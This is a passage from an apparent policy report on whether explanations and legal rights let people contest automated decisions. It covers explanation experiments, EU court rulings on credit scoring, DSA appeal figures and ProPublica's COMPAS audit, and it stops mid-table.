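He may instead think that the refusal was unfair. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, the usual name for advice on how to get a better result. Recourse assumes that the bank judged the applicant correctly and that he has to change, whereas an applicant who contests the decision maintains that he would have repaid the loan as he is and that the bank has to change its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a lender rejects an applicant because he lives in a neighbourhood where many people default. Advice to move would be a valid counterfactual, but it wouldn't address his complaint.

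Wachter and colleagues, whose 2017 work made counterfactuals a standard approach, expected them to help people both understand and contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes their reasoning that people would learn which "external factors and key variables" had contributed to a decision. The driver's case suggests that whether a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision depends partly on luck. It helps him if it happens to involve the fact he disputes, which depends on the bank's choice of distance measure.

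Neither explanation shows how the bank treats other people. Missed payments could receive a large attribution under a rule that predicts defaults well, or under one that unfairly penalises people whose employers pay them late. According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a refused applicant would need to check that the lender assessed her data accurately, test whether changes would alter the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants in order to challenge a decision. An attribution helps her check the data, and a counterfactual provides a single test. The comparison requires other people's records, which the driver, like the cleaner, does not have. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes how to train models so that different groups need similar effort to win approval, but an applicant cannot verify that a bank has done so.

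### What the early experiments measured

Several of the best-known experiments on how people read explanations date from before 2025. They mostly used simple models, so they are little help in judging how well anyone could explain a current AI system, but they are still informative about how people handle the kind of information that an attribution or counterfactual contains.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how many dollars it added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its prediction. In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction and then gave their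 own estimate of the price. All versions of the model made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare groups, so any differences between groups came from how the model was presented.

People who could see how a two-feature model calculated apartment prices were best at guessing its predictions, so transparency improved their understanding. It did not lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. Transparency made matters worse on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and badly overvalued the apartment. Participants who could see the calculation stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The result held up in a second experiment with prices at ordinary American levels.

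The researchers suspected information overload, with people too busy with the arithmetic to notice that the apartment was strange. When they added a warning about unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people who gave their own estimates before seeing the model were better at correcting its mistakes. An agency could similarly ask claimants to check the facts about themselves before showing them how the model weighed those facts. However, the participants were using a model to make a decision. People affected by a decision have a much stronger motive to look for mistakes and may know the relevant facts better.

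*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that put people closer to the position of someone affected by a decision. The 199 participants, 70 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of algorithms, tried to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to graduate school. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. The rest used one of four interfaces. The "white-box" versions had a bar chart of how each attribute contributed to the score, much like an attribution. In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, in effect producing their own counterfactuals. Everyone then answered 12 factual questions about the algorithm and rated their own understanding and trust from 1 to 7.

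| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

These averages are derived from Cheng and colleagues' regression results. People's actual understanding rose much more than their sense of how well they understood, and the differences in trust were not statistically significant. The best interface took people more than twice as long to use as the list, and they still got over a third of the questions wrong, even though the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers. Adding the chart raised scores but did not make people feel they understood more, perhaps because they could see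 how complicated the calculation was. An organisation that only asked recipients whether they felt informed would have missed the chart's benefit.

Some participants explained in their comments why understanding did not win them over. One was uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however many factors it considered. Another wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. A better chart would not have addressed either concern.

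### Specialists misread explanations too

In the admissions experiment, the interfaces helped people to a similar extent whatever their education or technical background, which complicates the idea that explanations work for experts and fail the public. Participants with a university degree scored about one question higher than those without. People who rated themselves as technically literate also rated their understanding of the algorithm more highly, but they did not answer more questions correctly.

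*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, another only stated each move, and the third displayed numbers without labels. The numbers were the values the robot had calculated for its possible actions, but the researchers did not explain this or show which number belonged to which action, so nobody could have used them to learn the reason for a move.

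Both groups nevertheless read meaning into the numbers, and the AI students did so more. Their odds of ranking the number robot higher were about twice those of the other group. They also judged it more intelligent than the robot that stated its moves, whereas people without an AI background showed no clear preference. The students had already taken exams on the technique behind the numbers. They seem to have learned to look for a system's reasoning in its numbers, and they applied that lesson where it did not hold. Students aren't professional auditors, and an auditor with access to the system could have asked what the numbers meant. Still, the experiment shows that technical knowledge can make people more likely to trust an explanation because it looks technical.

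Machine-learning practitioners also have difficulty with explanation tools. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) draws on earlier research, including a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use interpretability tools, for the principle that tests of such tools should cover how well people understand the underlying ideas as well as how they use the tools. The paper then describes a study in which ten practitioners tried a new explanation tool. Most could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each outcome is before the model considers any evidence). The paper recommends tutorials even for experienced practitioners.

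Experts in other fields may find the standard charts no easier to understand than laypeople do. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations in the context of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some thought SHAP charts helped them understand the model overall, but others found them confusing or potentially misleading. One called a chart "too difficult for me". A lawyer or ombudsman who takes up the bus driver's case may therefore need the chart explained in plain language as much as he does.

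Expertise helps with some tasks. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) gave laypeople and doctors SHAP charts alone, with generic text, or with text that a language model had adapted to the context. Laypeople found the charts much clearer with text, and clearest with the adapted version. Whether the text was generic or adapted made little difference to doctors, because they could use their medical knowledge to interpret the charts. The experiment measured how understandable people found the explanations, not whether they interpreted them correctly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews research in which only machine-learning experts benefited from explanations of how a model had learned.

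*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites Grote and Paulo's argument that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which we can't assume laypeople have. Few specialists have both either. The doctors had medical knowledge, while the AI students had technical knowledge and still misjudged the robot. An affected person often knows facts about their own case that matter more than either kind of expertise. The driver, for example, knows whether he missed the payment, which no data scientist can work out from the model.

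### Trust can rise without understanding

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, tested whether people trust a government algorithm more when its decision is explained or when outside experts can inspect it. According to Valderrama and colleagues, a representative sample of 897 Dutch people read hypothetical cases in which the government refused a visa because the applicant had visited a "suspect country", or used an algorithm to decide whether to search a house for evidence of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust in the algorithm in both cases. Letting experts inspect it increased trust only in the fraud case, where officials had more discretion. In a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues, explanations again increased trust, but accessibility also mattered. FORRT's entry on the study in a database of replications therefore records the outcome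 as mixed.

These respondents did not have to interpret a real explanation or find a mistake in one, so their answers concern how a government appears when it explains itself. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, reached a similar result in two experiments on recommendations that the Dutch police give to citizens. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted. Explanations of every kind increased trust, including trust that people showed in their behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may simply appreciate the government's effort. This trust benefits a police force with a sound algorithm, but an agency with a bad one could gain it just as easily.

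A commercial experiment illustrates the risk. *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes a trial on an e-commerce platform whose algorithm had blocked 16,399 purchases. Most customers received a standard message about "customer-related issues", and every one of them contacted customer support. For every seventh blocked purchase, the platform added a sentence saying it blocked such purchases to protect customers' financial well-being. These customers were 7.4% less likely to complain, and support staff closed their complaints almost two hours sooner.

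The added sentence did not explain what had happened to the customer's account or how to fix the problem. The article treats the fall in complaints as a benefit for both sides and reports that customers completed no fewer purchases. For a welfare claimant, though, complaining may be the only way to get a wrong decision reversed. If a kind sentence about the purpose of fraud checks persuaded the cleaner to accept her high score, she would feel better informed but be less likely to get her money back.

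In a follow-up experiment, people took a visual test and were told that they had failed. When offered a second chance, those who were told what they had done wrong were more likely to take it, and more satisfied, than those who got only a general statement of purpose or no explanation. When there was no second chance, both kinds of explanation were equally satisfying. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether people have received information they can use, especially when an organisation gives them no opportunity to use it. People may even feel that they understand an algorithm without having read an explanation, merely because they believe one is available.

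### Few explanation methods are tested on people

Most research papers on explainable AI do not test explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

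The true share is probably higher, because a paper could include a user test without mentioning it in the abstract, and some of the 18,254 papers did not propose an explanation method. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated their methods with users. They also point out that even a tenfold error in their search would leave 93% of papers without a test. On either estimate, most researchers who call a method explainable have not checked whether anyone understands the explanations.

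Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers only asked participants whether they considered the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Asking the experts who helped design a method cannot replace testing it on users, because these experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most user studies do not report enough about participants' expertise for a reader to compare the results. Many studies rely on online workers who want to finish quickly because they are paid per task. These workers may read an explanation much less carefully than someone whose application was refused.

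In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants used AI advice to decide whether to accept loan applications. Those who saw counterfactuals generally reported understanding less of what was on the screen than those who saw other explanations. Twelve participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, eight said something similar about feature-based explanations, and six about counterfactuals. However, participants were playing the lender, who has less use than the applicant for a counterfactual's advice on how to qualify.

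The format of a counterfactual also affects how much it helps. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to different types of explanation. Some saw a point counterfactual, which for the bus driver would be a debt of exactly €3,500. Others saw an interval, such as any debt up to €3,500. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model, and the trust they demonstrated in it, compared with a control group. An interval tells the driver that a debt of €3,400 would also be acceptable, which a single figure leaves unclear. This change is easy to make, though a lender would have to check that its model approved everyone in the range.

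Studies comparing laypeople and experts are still small and tend to focus on whether people like the explanations. *ContextualSHAP* relied on ratings of how understandable the explanations seemed. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts tasks with explanation tools to assess the interface's usability and their satisfaction with the explanations. Neither design can show which group would be better at spotting a wrong decision.

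### From understanding a decision to contesting it

A direct test of whether explanations empower people would give them decisions about themselves, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they got corrected. None of the experiments described above did this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues counted corrections, but their participants were correcting price estimates and did not need anyone's permission. Cheng and colleagues tested understanding thoroughly and asked about trust, but gave no one a rejection to appeal. The e-commerce trial involved real refusals, but the researchers wanted to reduce the number of complaints rather than help more of them succeed.

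One expert in *The explanation dialogues* observed that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The driver can dispute the missed payment with a bank statement, without knowing what a Shapley value is, if he knows that the record counted against him and if somebody has the authority to change it. A list of the data the bank used and a telephone number may be more useful to him than either mathematical explanation. He would need more help to challenge the 6-point penalty, because he would have to dispute the rule itself and he has seen only its effect on him.

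*Beyond Explanation* proposes a legal right that would help the driver more. "Counterfactual interrogation rights" would let people rerun a decision with different inputs and use the results as evidence in an appeal, without the operator having to disclose how the model works. The driver could enter a record with no missed payments and see that he would get the loan. If the bank displayed scores as well as decisions, he could then restore the missed payment, lower his debt from €5,100 to €5,000, and discover the penalty when his score rose by more than 6 points.

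The admissions experiment somewhat supports this idea, since people learned most from interfaces that let them change the inputs. They also needed more time, so a bank would have to give applicants long enough to find a useful test. The company would probably want to cap the number of tests, because customers might use unlimited tests to copy its model or game it. Even with unlimited tests on his own data, the driver would learn only how the model treats people with the details he thought to enter. To find out whether it wrongly rejects bus drivers more often than office workers, somebody would have to collect results from many applicants and find out who later repaid their loans.

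## Do people use their rights to an explanation and an appeal?

The bus driver with the wrongly recorded missed payment needs to see his data and have the error corrected. EU law gives him a right to both, and sometimes to an explanation. But he has to know about these rights, use them and get the bank or credit bureau to comply.

### What people can demand

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 22 bars organisations from using automation alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human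 review the case, give their own view and contest the result.

Organisations can use the word "solely" in Article 22 to avoid its requirements. If an official glances at the cleaner's file before stopping her payments, the city can argue that the software did not make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar argument from credit bureaus in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

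SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells companies scores predicting whether people will pay. After a lender refused a woman called OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Those customers generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so they could not have explained it to her.

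In December 2023, five years after OQ complained to a regulator, the CJEU held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. The ruling lets people in OQ's position demand an explanation from the bureau, which has the information.

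Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help the cleaner more, because it also covers decisions that officials base on a high-risk AI system's output. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

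It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so until December 2027 an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

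Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders that refuse credit must, without being asked, either state their main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this duty to complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. Circulars only interpret the law, so the duty remains, but applicants can no longer cite that circular as current official guidance.

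### The refused €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most detailed ruling so far on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The bureau went to court, claiming that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what she already had. It had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the bureau had arrived at the score.

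That ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. She asked the city of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the bureau comply. The city refused because it considered the existing information sufficient, although the bureau had added nothing since losing in court. By then CK had completed the first five of the six steps from information to power, but nobody was enforcing the judgment she had won.

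She took the city to court, and the judges appointed an expert to specify what the bureau owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data about her that the bureau had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which it assigned different data the same value

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian judges had good reason to want a check, because the information the bureau had given CK showed that her credit standing was very good, but its actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

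In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The bureau can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough. If the bureau's real assessment differed from the one it had sent her, it must explain the difference.

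The ruling favours readers like CK over specialists. Most customers couldn't use a formula, but a statistician helping CK could have used it to recalculate her score and show that the bureau's account was false. A plain-language explanation is easier to read than a formula but harder to verify. A counterfactual can also leave out the fact that is wrong, as the bus driver's did. The CJEU partly deals with this by pointing out that people have a separate right to check their personal data, which the driver could use to find the missed payment.

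If the bureau claims that a trade secret outweighs CK's rights, it must give the supposedly secret information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket exclusion breaches the GDPR. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including any in the list of scores that the expert wanted. A judge or regulator can therefore make the comparison that CK cannot, but she has to trust their conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

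The CJEU only interprets EU law, so the case went back to the court in Vienna. More than five years had passed since CK first won in court.

### Proving that the score mattered

German courts are still working out who can use the right established in the SCHUFA judgment. On 21 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the judgments in four cases about what SCHUFA has to explain, and the court in Dresden must hear them again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the right to more detail depends on whether a company based its decision about the contract largely on the score.

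This is difficult for a customer to show, because the evidence is in the company's files. A bank may also have looked at the applicant's salary and existing loans, and only the bank knows how much each counted. Hesse (2026) writes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the judges made it easier for consumers to prove their case, but SCHUFA does not have to provide any additional information for now.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing the model they concern. She thinks they set a dangerous course for the future. Someone who wants to check how a score works before applying for a mortgage has no refusal to rely on, and may have to risk being turned down to find out what to correct.

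### How many people contest decisions?

People send requests for explanations to individual companies, which have no general duty to publish how many they receive. Complaints about content moderation are much better documented. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and the rule the platform relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint.

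*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through these internal systems in about two years, and that platforms overturned around 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the almost 50 million reversals, which affected posts and accounts, as evidence that the law has given users more power.

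The rate of complaints is probably still low. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so users may contest a few per cent of them at most. The 30% figure doesn't measure how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people are more likely to complain about decisions they think are mistaken. The totals also include decisions that people made without AI.

A user whose complaint is rejected by a platform can go to an independent out-of-court body, but almost no one does. Pingen reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, while platforms had rejected about 115 million complaints, or roughly one review for every 64,000 rejections. The bodies count cases in different ways and over different periods, so the exact ratio means little, but even ten times as many cases would be a tiny share of the rejections.

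One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Only about 3,300 were within its scope, and it had issued about 1,500 decisions by then. So even among the few users who found the centre, only about one in seven had received a decision.

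American health insurance provides a base rate for appeals against refusals in general, but not for appeals against AI decisions, because insurers also refuse many claims without AI. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers refused about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed against fewer than 1% of these refusals, or fewer than 850,000. Some of the refusals they didn't appeal against will have involved small sums or billing mistakes that a doctor's office could correct, but that seems unlikely to explain all of them.

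### What makes people more likely to appeal

The table compares the conditions under which people contest these decisions with those for requesting an explanation of a credit score in the EU.

| | Complaint to a platform | Out-of-court body | Refused US health claim | Explanation of a credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Statement of reasons sent to the user | Mentioned in the statement, but little known | Refusal notice with appeal rights | Usually only if the person asks |
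| Effort | Online form on the same platform | New form on another website | Letters and often medical records | Written request, possibly followed by a lawsuit |
| Deadline | At least six months | Six months for removals at Appeals Centre Europe | 180 days | None for making a request |
| Stakes | A post or an account | A post or an account | Treatment or a medical bill | A loan or a contract |
| Outcome | About 30% overturned | Decision does not bind the platform | Insurer often upholds its refusal | Explanation, but no new decision |

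Platform users and patients both have about six months to appeal, so deadlines can't explain much of the difference. Patients hardly ever appeal, even though a refused operation matters far more than a deleted video. Some of them are ill, and an appeal may require a letter from a busy doctor. A platform user can complain within a minute on the same screen that shows the decision.

The chance of success may also affect whether people appeal. KFF's *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023* found that insurers often upheld their refusals when patients appealed. But the odds can only influence people who know them. A statement of reasons could include the share of similar complaints that succeed, which would take the platform little effort and help users decide whether to appeal.

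Out-of-court bodies take little effort to use, but few people know about them. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, emphasises that they must be independent and charge users little or nothing. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in more people using these bodies. The centre itself has called them Europe's best-kept secret. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre covers six platforms and accepts disputes about potentially harmful content that a platform has left up, so it could help people attacked in a post as well as people who wrote one.

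Platforms can also make these bodies less useful by not cooperating. Appeals Centre Europe complained that YouTube was effectively denying its users access to out-of-court settlement. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also names platforms' participation and information-sharing as constraints. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, another settlement body, so they too are interested parties. Still, their concern has a legal basis, because a settlement body cannot impose its decision.

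None of these figures comes from an experiment that varied one condition at a time. The comparison can rule out simple explanations, such as longer deadlines, but the two sectors differ in too many ways for it to show how much each condition contributes. It suggests that people use their rights more when the decision comes with a reason and a button for contesting it. By contrast, people normally get a GDPR explanation only after they realise there is something to ask about.

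### SCHUFA's simpler score

SCHUFA has tried to make its scores easier to understand by changing the scoring system instead of adding explanations to the old one. The bureau holds data on some 68 million people, so the new score it introduced in March 2026 matters to almost every adult in Germany. PwC Legal reports that the number of inputs fell from about 250 to 12. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) puts the old number at around 100, perhaps because it counts criteria rather than individual data attributes.

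According to the credit bureau SCHUFA, people receive points for each of the 12 criteria and can add them up themselves to get their score, which ranges from 100 to 999. Companies and individuals see the same score. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

An additive score would make the bus driver's refusal easier to explain, because the points for one criterion do not depend on the others. He could subtract his points from the maximum for each criterion and see where he lost most. But such a score cannot include an extra penalty for having both debt and a missed payment, even if people with both default more often than either fact alone would suggest.

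Early complaints give a mixed picture of how well people understand the new score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses cases that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. vzbv, the centres' national federation, selected cases that stood out, so the analysis cannot show how common the problems are. Some people still could not work out why their rating had dropped. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts received 695 points and considered himself harmed. Another person's rating had risen under the old system and fallen a day later under the new one.

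Other complainants understood the criteria well enough to object to them. They asked why moving house, switching to a cheaper bank or never having needed a credit card should lower their scores. A 22-year-old argued that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks. People could hardly have objected so specifically when the bureau kept its factors secret. The simpler score helped them judge the system but didn't give them a way to change it.

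Correcting data was not always easy either. SCHUFA offered to correct how long one person had lived at an address only if they supplied a registration certificate, which they had to pay for. Another person asked for a review and learned only that the score was correct and could not be changed. vzbv also found that people felt they had to avoid changing providers to protect their scores. A transparent score can therefore influence behaviour more than a secret one, because people know what to avoid.

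There is little evidence of how many people look up their scores. At the end of 2025, 700,000 customers paid for subscriptions from SCHUFA and its subsidiary Forteil, 83,000 more than a year earlier, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. That is about 1% of the people SCHUFA holds data on. The figure predates the new score, covers services such as identity fraud protection, and leaves out people who use the free account that SCHUFA launched in December 2025. It is therefore a very poor measure of how many people use the explanation tool.

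Lenders may also rely on a score other than the public one. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA still runs other models, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) describes these as scores that consumers cannot see. SCHUFA denies that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). But if a bank refuses someone because of their mortgage score, knowing the 12 public criteria may not help them find out why.

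### Who benefits from individual rights?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale anticipated many of these problems in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), before the GDPR took effect. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which lawmakers give people rights that most lack the time, money and expertise to use. An organisation can comply with the law while little changes for the people affected. This is hardest for those who already have the most to deal with. The cleaner would have to write to the city, study its reply and perhaps find a lawyer while her payments are stopped, whereas a well-off borrower could pay someone to do it.

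The available evidence supports much of this objection. CK litigated for years over a contract worth €120 a year, which few people would do for the money alone. Complaint rates for platforms and insurers suggest that most people accept or ignore a refusal, even when appealing is free. But the published figures don't show whether poorer people use these rights less, so it is only a plausible inference that the burden is unequal in these systems.

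The main reply is that a right can help people who never use it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on CK's case, states that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. Under the ruling, no credit bureau in the EU can satisfy the GDPR by sending a customer an incomprehensible formula, and no member state can give trade secrets automatic priority. Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about what customers could now demand. That letter could change how the industry responds to people who have never heard of the case.

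OQ's case may have had an even wider effect. SCHUFA introduced its simpler score just over two years after losing in Luxembourg, although it attributes the change to new consumer habits and a demand for control over data. The timing alone doesn't prove that the judgment caused the change. German lawmakers have also written new rules on scoring in § 37a of the federal data protection act, which were due to apply from November 2026. vzbv expects the rules to strengthen consumers' rights but doubts that they will cover every external credit score.

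Other victories have helped only the person who won them. In September 2025, acting on complaints initiated by the campaign group noyb, the Austrian authority prohibited another credit bureau, KSV1870, from scoring a consumer for automated decisions without consent. The ban covered only the complainant's data, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. A platform can similarly restore a wrongly deleted post and keep using the filter that deleted it. Eder and colleagues therefore propose feedback loops between settlement bodies and platforms, so that platforms could learn from individual disputes and correct the same mistake for users who never complained.

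## What have journalists' audits changed, and what did they need?

Members of the public usually lack the records needed to check whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Journalists have run such checks several times, testing the systems themselves as well as reporting what officials and critics thought of them. Their best-known audit examined a score that American judges see when deciding whom to keep in jail.

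### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial program, developed by Northpointe, that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. No question asks about race, but one asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison.

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the scores that judges in Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whom to release before trial. It compares Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, with Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter who had already served five years for armed robbery. Borden scored 8 and Prater 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing from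 a warehouse.

A few chosen cases cannot prove bias, so the reporters also analysed the county's records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they picked Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. At their request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Of the 400 records they checked, 3.75% were wrong.

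For the main comparison, they included 7,214 people they could follow for two years and counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table gives their results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
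| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score (805 of 1,795 Black defendants). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants and a lower false negative rate, so both differences favoured white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

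Northpointe rejected the analysis, citing the positive predictive value in the last row of the table. This is the share of people with a higher score who went on to reoffend. The two figures are close, so a higher score indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Other critics of ProPublica checked the individual scores and concluded that each corresponded to a similar rate of reoffending in both groups.

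### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values are tied together. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends. This is the group's base rate. The program correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

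FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 members of group A and 400 members of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the program flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 of 500 | 240 of 400 |
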